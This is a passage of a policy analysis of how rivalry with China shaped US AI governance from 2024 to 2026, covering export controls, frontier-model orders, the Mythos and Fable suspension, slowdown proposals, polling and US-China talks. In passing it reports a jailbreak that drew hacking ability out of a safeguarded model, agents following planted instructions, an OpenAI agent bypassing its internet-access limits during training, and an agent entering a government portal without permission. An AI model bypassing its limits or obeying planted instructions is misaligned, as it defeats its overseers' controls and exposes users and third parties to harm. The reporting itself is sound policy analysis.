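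The objection about losing to China seems to have delayed the order by twelve days and cut the government's time to examine a model by up to 60 days. If fear of losing to China had decided the matter, Trump would have had the same reason to refuse in June, because a review of any length can delay a release and the signed order could still turn into licensing. The shorter window fits Sacks's warning about lost time, but some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, and companies have commercial reasons for wanting less delay. Nobody can tell how much of the cut came from fear of China and how much from companies wanting to sell their products sooner.

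The window may also matter less than its length suggests. Under either version, a developer could give the government a week, or nothing at all. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, admitted that 90 days was a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race, and doubted that the government's testers could handle every model that might be waiting in that time. They cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models.

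A bigger weakness of the comparison is that it starts too late, because officials had already ruled out compulsory review by the time the draft leaked. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe voluntary cooperation as the most the administration would accept in AI policy. Years of talk about beating China may have helped to set that limit, but comparing two drafts that both stay within it can't show whether that talk did. The objection on record, from Wiles, was about picking winners, which is an older Republican worry about government in general.

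Both versions leave out most of the shared risks. The tests cover cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that hid its goals from its developer, would be covered only if it was also good at hacking. The order helps with cyber misuse, because hospitals and banks can repair their systems before criminals get the same tools, but it does nothing directly about loss of control.

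### Chips for China

China is the target of the chip controls, so any argument for them had to mention it. The official case in October 2022 was mostly military. The Commerce Department said that China used advanced chips for weapons and for surveillance that violated human rights. Officials who worried about AGI had a further reason to support the controls, but the official case didn't depend on it.

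The later history of the controls is more useful for judging the China frame, because successive officials have used the frame to justify both tightening and loosening them. Biden's administration closed gaps in the controls in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world and extended controls to the weights of some models. Trump's administration declined to enforce that rule and loosened the controls with the H20 deal of July 2025.

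On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department went further with a rule that lets companies apply, case by case, to sell China chips as good as Nvidia's H200. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, explains how Trump then took a share of the money from these sales. The government may not normally tax exports, so the next day he put a 25 per cent tariff on importing these chips into the United States. The tariff works as an export fee because the chips pass through the country on their way to China. CNAS considers the H200 significantly better than any chip China can get at home.

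The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, requires an independent American laboratory to check each product's performance and Chinese buyers to screen their customers. These conditions concern the chips' speed and who gets them. Requiring buyers to test the models they train would have addressed misuse more directly.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Opponents also want America to stay ahead, but argue that the sales work against that. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the faster Blackwell chips for American customers, because both need the same type of memory. The estimate assumes suppliers can't make more of that memory.

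Congress has mostly wanted tighter controls. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would give Congress 30 days to block an export licence. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reports that it would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. By July, the Senate Armed Services Committee had included the bill in its defence package. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to companies including a subsidiary of the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, according to Forkast, but it still barred Blackwell sales.

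The bureau has also tightened some rules. It confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to buy advanced chips wherever they operate, a 2023 requirement that companies weren't sure was still enforced, according to The Blaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands*. Washington tightened the controls again in November 2026, in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

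Almost everyone involved invoked competition with China, so that framing can't explain why the policy changed direction. Nvidia's sales, the tariff revenue, trade talks and Congress's distrust of Beijing explain more of the changes. The controls reduce misuse only if they hold China back, so a case-by-case policy that allows sales of better chips than China could make gives up part of that benefit. Kessler's justification for the policy is about American industry, not safety.

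### Tests of Chinese models

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September. Besides the results on malicious requests described earlier, it found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow harmful instructions that an attacker had planted for them to encounter. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Party claims more often than the American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance.

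The tests of planted instructions and malicious requests are relevant to misuse. A company can learn from them that its DeepSeek agent may send passwords to a thief, and they would be just as useful for a model from any other country. The test for Party claims is not relevant to misuse or loss of control. None of the tests places a duty on DeepSeek or its users, so any safety benefit depends on people reading the results and choosing a different model, and a criminal looking for weak safeguards won't do that.

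CAISI also tests American models before release, under voluntary agreements that the Commerce Department signed with leading developers in 2026. This testing covers more of the most capable models and doesn't depend on the China frame. But showing that it is useful against a rival may help CAISI get money from Congress, which would indirectly benefit safety. Comparing CAISI's budget requests and hearings before and after the DeepSeek evaluation would help show whether that happened.

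### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

Ten days after signing a voluntary order, the administration imposed a compulsory restriction on two American models. On 12 June 2026, a letter from Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a licence. Fable is the public version of Mythos, with extra safeguards. The rule covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

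The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that could give Fable's users some of Mythos's hacking abilities. Amazon had reported it, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and the government never published the evidence needed to check its account.

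According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied partly on a regulation that lets the department require licences when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported abilities give that worry some factual basis. But the restriction applied equally to a British hospital and a Canadian lawyer, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

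The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software wasn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that legislators thought it didn't already have it. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued.

Other motives could explain the letter. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose", and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, couldn't tell whether the letter was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. He found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while keeping British people away from American models (Kahn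 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners.

The government exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Those promises could reduce misuse by anyone, American or foreign, though they bind only one company. The original restriction was poorly aimed at misuse because it would still have let an American criminal use the models.

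The case also counts against the belief that American officials will never slow their own developers while China is competing. Officials took two of the best American models off the market for more than two weeks. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, argued that this would help China by persuading Chinese-born researchers to go home. The June order's ban on licensing did not prevent the move, because it covers only powers under that section of the order, not export law. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the government would improvise when a frightening model appeared. Lutnick's letter came ten days after the June order, which had called for a process within 60 days.

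### Whether the China frame decides outcomes

| Rule | Who invoked China | Outcome | Other likely causes | Bearing on shared risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opponents | Passed, then vetoed | California's economy, focus on large models | Misuse and loss of control |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Supporters | Senate removed it | States' powers, children, musicians | Would have blocked state safeguards |
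| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Supporters | Signed, but states carried on | Cost of complying with many laws | Discourages state safeguards |
| Draft order on frontier models, May 2026 | Sacks and Trump, against it | Pulled | Dislike of regulation, rivalry between agencies | Cyber misuse only |
| Signed version, June 2026 | Sacks, for a shorter review | Signed, with 30 days instead of 90 | Fear of Mythos, companies' wish to sell sooner | Cyber misuse only |
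| Chip controls, 2022 to 2026 | Supporters and opponents | Tightened, loosened, partly tightened again | Military worries, sales, trade talks | Some misuse, if they hold China back |
| CAISI's tests of Chinese models, 2025 | The administration | Published | Ordinary computer security | Some misuse, through warnings |
| Suspension of Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Commerce Department, in its legal grounds | Imposed, then lifted | The jailbreak, hostility to Anthropic | Cyber misuse, briefly |
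| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Some opponents of state laws | Became law | Public worry about AI | Disclosure about both |

Most of these cases would probably have turned out much the same if nobody had mentioned China. Senators rejected the moratorium because of concerns about children, musicians and their states' powers. Newsom gave reasons other than China, and the arguments over selling the H200 were largely about who would gain. The draft order of May 2026 is the case where the China framing most plausibly decided the outcome, which was a short delay and a shorter review.

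The frame seems to affect whom a rule restricts. The measures it helped advance mainly restrict Chinese companies, foreigners or state legislatures. None requires American developers to test all their most powerful models for every serious danger, including loss of control, which is the rule safety advocates most want. This fits critics' claim that the frame crowds out such rules, but also the simpler explanation that American companies, unlike foreign ones, have votes and money behind them.

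The China frame may have mattered most in June 2026, when officials wanted to act quickly against a dangerous model. They used a compulsory power from a body of law about foreign adversaries, so they wrote a rule about the nationality of the model's users instead of its safeguards. They may have had no better power available, since Congress had passed no law that let the government stop a release on safety grounds. Anthropic itself was asking for such a law.

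## China and the 2026 debate over slowing down

The June letter from the Commerce Department stopped one company's models. A month later, people who build frontier models began asking for ways to slow the whole industry, and many of their opponents responded by talking about China. If framing AI policy around China weakens the case for slowing down, the effect should be visible in this debate.

### The letter from the laboratories

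In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full. The signatories thought that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to back joint work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. By one count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's. The signatories included many of the best-known researchers.

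The letter doesn't name China. The signatories wrote only that every company "and country" was under pressure not to slow down alone. Dean Ball, the former administration adviser who by then worked at OpenAI, was more specific in explaining why he had signed, saying he thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among developers that they might soon need to slow down, and that no lab could risk doing so alone. This is a problem between American companies as much as between countries. But the Trump administration had already argued that international governance of AI would hinder the United States in competing with China, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and opponents of the insiders' letter made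 the same argument.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further than the letter in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly because, he said, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer by helping to build its own successors. He was also worried by the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and thought that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

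His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

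Amodei had opposed a pause in 2023, when he warned senators about handing power to adversaries. In the new essay he gave a different reason for having opposed it, that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now saw more value in extra time, but he hadn't changed his mind about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insisted a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He wanted limits on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against distillation.

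So the China frame shaped even the leading proposal for slowing down, in which Amodei would let the pace depend partly on the size of the democracies' lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that America can't simply stop while China continues, but found Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities the lead was in, how long it would have to last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Those questions matter to anyone deciding how much safety to give up for a lead. Amodei's January essay, which discussed conquest at more length, answers them only in part.

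### Trump's reply and the White House accord

Trump rejected the idea within two days. Axios quoted him as writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also insisted that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", according to Rendall and colleagues. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* reported that he called the campaign a conspiracy.

His two claims are in tension. If the United States leads and will go on leading, it has room for some delay. The warning about losing to China is stronger when the lead is small and at risk, which is how David Sacks described it. He put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. And a president is only a guardrail if he is willing to stop a company when something looks dangerous, as Trump's administration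 had done to Anthropic in June.

On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD came to the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories accepted four layers of control:

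- Staff monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common auditor and no single way of testing. The accord's use of outside evaluators resembles Amodei's first step. But none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so Trump could sign without going back on anything he had said about winning.

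Trump was still rejecting calls for joint safety work when he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Days earlier, the White House had said that the two governments would begin a regular dialogue on the subject (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a November interview with CBS, Trump accepted that AI needed guardrails but again warned against falling behind China. By then he was citing China to argue about how strict the guardrails should be, which is a smaller claim than the one he made in September.

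### What Beijing rejected

China's response was hostile. The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's main publisher, saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". A newspaper editorial is weaker evidence of government policy than a speech or a diplomatic note. Alberto, who quotes the editorial in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also says Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook". This is doubtful, because The Decoder had used that phrase in its headline about Amodei's June essay.

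Still, the complaint is understandable, because Amodei was asking China to join a slowdown after the democracies had agreed on the rules, and to do without the best chips in the meantime. A Chinese leader who accepted would be agreeing to stay behind. The *Global Times* editorial objected to barriers and exclusion, which shows that Beijing dislikes this offer but not whether it would refuse one that bound both countries equally.

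Chinese scholars had already questioned Anthropic's motives. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it suggested that laboratories slow down or pause. The suspicion is fair, and some American commentators shared it, but it is not evidence of whether a slowdown would make anyone safer.

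Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, asks why Beijing isn't already slowing AI, given how readily it suppresses things it considers harmful. Chinese leaders may think the danger is small or distant. They may also expect that they could stop their own companies quickly if the danger grew. Either belief would make them less interested in a joint slowdown, whatever Americans said about racing.

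### If only the United States slowed down

The most common objection is that an American slowdown would let China take the lead. Leavy (2026) made this point in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and praised Trump's instincts. The objection holds only if Chinese developers keep roughly their present pace while American developers slow down, the slowdown lasts long enough for the Chinese developers to catch up, and it matters who is ahead at that point.

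The assumption about Chinese speed is the most doubtful. In December 2026 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American work. Chinese developers benefit from that work through distillation and by copying methods that American companies have already shown to work, which spares them failed experiments.

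Different kinds of slowdown would therefore have different effects. Suppose American companies kept building but held each new model back for six more months of testing. If following American models saves Chinese developers about six months, the delay would set both sides back by about the same amount, and the gap would hardly change or might even widen. Limits on computing power or on using AI to automate research would shrink the lead more, because they would slow American progress itself. ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up a good part of the lead, but not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than one might expect. China is also short of chips, and 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in computing power at about 16 to one.

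This is the best answer to Sacks, but it has weak points. Nobody can observe how Chinese companies would do without American models to follow, so the 13 to 14 months is an inference. A slowdown also wouldn't undo what they have already learned, so they would start six or seven months behind and lose only future help. If American companies held new models back but failed to protect them, spies could still steal the weights.

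### How long a slowdown the lead allows

Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could slow down enough to gain this time without giving up the American lead. A year or two is longer than any public estimate of that lead, so companies could slow down that much and stay ahead only if Chinese progress slowed as well.

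Suppose American companies are 12 months from some dangerous capability at their present speed, and Chinese companies are 6.5 months behind them. If the American companies work at half speed, they get there after 24 months and gain a year for safety. The effect on their lead depends on how much Chinese developers slow down when they have less American work to follow.

| Chinese speed during the slowdown | China gets there after | The United States gets there after |
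|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18.5 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters of the present speed | 24.7 months | 24 months |
| Half the present speed | 37 months | 24 months |

If America slowed down and China didn't, China would come first, as critics of a slowdown argue. A fall of about a quarter in China's speed would be enough to keep America just ahead. Tighter export controls and better protection of models could help slow China by that much, which is why Amodei wants them together with the slowdown. But they also give Chinese leaders less reason to accept limits of their own.

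Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, was more concrete. He proposed legislation with five parts, including embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thought this was far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short to allow this. He proposed pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States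 would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland and Amodei agree that China limits how long the United States can slow down alone, but they disagree about how much time safety research needs. Someone who expects to solve the main problems in a year can rely on the American lead and some luck, while someone who expects them to take a decade needs an agreement with Beijing. Lifland therefore sees a small lead as a reason to negotiate, whereas Sacks uses it as a reason to hurry.

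### Whether anyone could check a joint slowdown

An agreement would answer the objection about handing China the lead, if both sides kept it. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* argues that they wouldn't. It says that satellites can see smoke but not the progress of an AI model, and that no inspector could check companies across a country as large and closed as China, so a deal would slow down only the United States. It compares such a deal to the Paris climate agreement, under which, it says, America promised quick emissions cuts while China could keep increasing its emissions until about 2030.

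The Paris Agreement is a poor comparison for a pacing agreement. Under Paris, each country published its own target, and China's allowed its emissions to grow from the start. The article is therefore describing a lopsided bargain, which good inspection wouldn't have changed. A pacing agreement could set the same limit for the United States and China.

Verification is still difficult because, as Sullivan said, chips are easier to count than algorithms. A company can improve its models by finding better methods, without new buildings. Limits on AI that does AI research would be even harder to verify, because the work looks like ordinary programming. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who took part in the *ModelTalk* discussion, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier, although he prefers talk of pacing to talk of a pause.

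The objection would settle the matter, though, only if verification were impossible, or so poor that a country could build a decisive lead before anyone noticed. If the tools for it merely haven't been developed, the objection supports the July letter, whose signatories asked for them to be built. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification methods and write joint guidelines for rapid progress. Amodei's evaluators might become one such method, but companies in each country would be unlikely to admit evaluators from the other.

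In a statement of 4 September from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to work together and said a coordinated effort to pace development was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. American companies can coordinate in this way without China's agreement, and an American court could enforce a law requiring them to.

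### The pauses that happened

While politicians argued about whether America could risk slowing down, its two leading AI developers paused some of their training. On 18 August OpenAI said that, after the Hugging Face attack, it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

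OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed the limits on its internet access during training on the 20th, and that the company then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

No Chinese developer announced a matching pause, so the belief that American companies can't slow down unless China does is false for pauses of a few weeks. Two weeks is about 7 per cent of a lead of six and a half months, and the companies evidently thought unsafe agents were the more urgent problem.

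These pauses are weak evidence of how companies would handle longer ones. Each company stopped only after something had gone wrong in its own systems, when it also had lawyers, customers and investigators to think about. Each paused only part of its work and could still sell its existing models. A company might behave very differently if it had to stop for a year because of a danger that hadn't yet appeared. But the pauses do suggest that fear of China matters less inside AI companies than in Washington, since rival American companies would be the first to gain customers.

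### What the public says

Trump's argument might still work if voters feared losing to China more than they feared unsafe AI. Survey results depend heavily on how the question describes the choice.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported an early experiment on this framing in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). In June 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults, all of whom read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while three other groups, chosen at random, each read a different short article. One argued that America must invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

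Respondents then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to stay ahead of China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average people agreed weakly with both, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated. Of the articles, only the warning with Musk's quotation had a clear effect, lowering support for military investment.

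The experiment compared different ways of talking about a race with China, and even the control group read about an arms race. The article about staying ahead had little effect, but that doesn't show that race talk fails to move the public. The experiment also asked about weapons, in a year when few Americans had used a chatbot.

Later surveys described the choice differently.

| Survey | What people chose between | Result |
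|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75 per cent of Republicans and of Democrats chose the careful approach |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | Keeping rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80 per cent to 9 per cent for keeping the rules |
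| Lundgren and Tallberg, 2025 | Pairs of proposals that favoured safety or innovation | Americans clearly preferred safety |

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI rules, asked a question that made caution sound like a defence against foreign enemies, so a respondent who feared China could choose either answer. Gallup's partner was founded by Eric Schmidt, who did much to spread the China frame, yet their question produced an even larger majority for safety rules. Respondents who chose those rules had to accept slower development, but the question didn't mention that a rival might get ahead. A person who wants safety rules "even if" progress slows may change their mind on hearing that China won't slow down.

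The most careful of these studies is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 each in the United States and China. Respondents compared pairs of made-up proposals that differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The random variation let the researchers work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

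Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a proposal that put safety first. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but their result could have been due to chance. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans showed no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules.

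Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with research on trade and the environment, where people's views tend to follow their country's competitive position. That may be right, but the proposals in their survey didn't say which countries would join. An American who would welcome common rules with Britain might reject the same rules with China, and the two reactions could cancel out in the average. Chinese respondents may have preferred national rules because they trust their government or dislike Western institutions, without thinking about a race. People in China may also be careful about what they say in a survey.

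The proposals also never asked people to give up a lead. Responses to them show that Americans favor safety when it is weighed against innovation in general, but not whether they would still favor it if the alternative were a Chinese victory. A fairer test of Trump's argument would randomly divide people into three groups and ask each whether American companies should slow down. The first group would be told nothing about China, the second that China would continue at full speed, and the third that China would also slow down and accept inspections. If support fell sharply in the second group and recovered in the third, voters would be worried about slowing down alone, and a politician could win them over with an agreement.

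## US–China talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

American voters could get such an agreement only if the two governments talked to each other about AI. The critics' last charge is that framing AI policy around competition with China prevents these talks, especially on misuse and loss of control. This charge is easier to check than claims about what officials believe, because governments usually announce their meetings and publish some account of them.

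### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The United States had tightened its chip export controls four weeks earlier. The two leaders also restored military contacts that China had cut off in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

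The one-day AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and a State Department colleague led the American delegation. According to Transformer, *Wired* had connected Chhabra, among other officials, with the chip controls. The diplomat in charge of China's relations with North America led the Chinese team. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods the same day. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

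Officials were still discussing a second round when Jake Sullivan visited Beijing that August, but it never took place. China objected mainly to the US chip controls, which American officials regarded as a matter of national security and refused to negotiate. Relations were also worsening for reasons unrelated to AI. In July, China had suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials also had good reason to wait for the result of the American election in November.

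The two countries supported each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations in 2024, which required little of either. In March, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI.

Biden and Xi held their last meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. They agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons and said that both countries should be prudent in developing military AI. Three days later, the congressional commission on China called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and on 2 December the United States tightened its chip controls again.

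### Rival plans, then a truce

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the new Trump administration refused to. By April the two countries were in a tariff war. In July they published rival AI plans three days apart. In the American AI Action Plan, the administration sought to get allies to adopt American technology and directed officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Each government was mainly trying to win over other countries, and neither plan included a proposal to resume the US–China talks begun in Geneva.

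Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year trade truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and the Chinese account of their meeting listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to restart official talks on AI.

The first round took place four months later, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. It was led by the two countries' trade negotiators, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng. A report by the Chinese state news agency, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges on AI as part of the two men's consultations on economic and trade issues. At the summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen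 on 19 November.

| Event | What the two sides agreed on AI | What followed | Rhetoric and chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI risks | The Geneva talks, six months later | Washington had just tightened chip controls |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing | No second round | Biden raised tariffs the same day |
| Lima, November 2024 | That humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No further talks under Biden | A call for an AGI "Manhattan Project", then tighter chip controls |
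| Rival plans, July 2025 | Nothing | No official round on AI that year | "Global dominance" in the Action Plan, but Nvidia could sell the H20 chip to China again |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To restart official talks | A round in September, led by trade negotiators | Politicians talked of winning, while Washington allowed some H200 sales |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | A second round planned for late November | Trump said that whoever wins AI wins |
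| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, that humans must be involved in military decisions | No written text | Trump rejected "globalist regulation", and Washington tightened chip controls that week |

### One agreement in two versions

The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the September summit, and China's State Council published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

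| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment of" it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

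The passages are otherwise so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording together. The White House described the dialogue as already existing, presumably counting the round that Bessent and He had just led, and left itself some freedom over the date. Neither difference would matter much if both sides wanted to meet.

Trump's term could cause more trouble later because it covers AI in general. An "SI incident" could be a chatbot leaking a customer's data. If the two governments ever want to discuss limits on superintelligence in the researchers' sense, the American side will have no separate term for it.

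Neither published passage mentions misuse or loss of control, although Xi had said at his meeting with Trump the day before the fact sheet that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The passages also don't specify who should attend the dialogue or how often it should meet.

The governments also did not explain what counts as an incident. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the Americans had proposed an alert system at the September talks for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz adds that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, American officials would have had to decide whether a company's mistake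 was a national security matter, and whether to report it before the Chinese found out.

### Whether the dialogue and the channel exist

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest description so far of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents to avoid misunderstandings. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

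VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that Bessent was describing what he expected to happen and didn't say whether the incident channel was working. Neither government has since announced that it is. Setting it up may just take time, although Washington and Moscow had their hotline running ten weeks after agreeing on it in 1963, and by early December about ten weeks had passed since the Washington summit. Trade negotiators have moved at a similar speed. They agreed on a Board of Trade in May, and it first met on 13 November, by video call.

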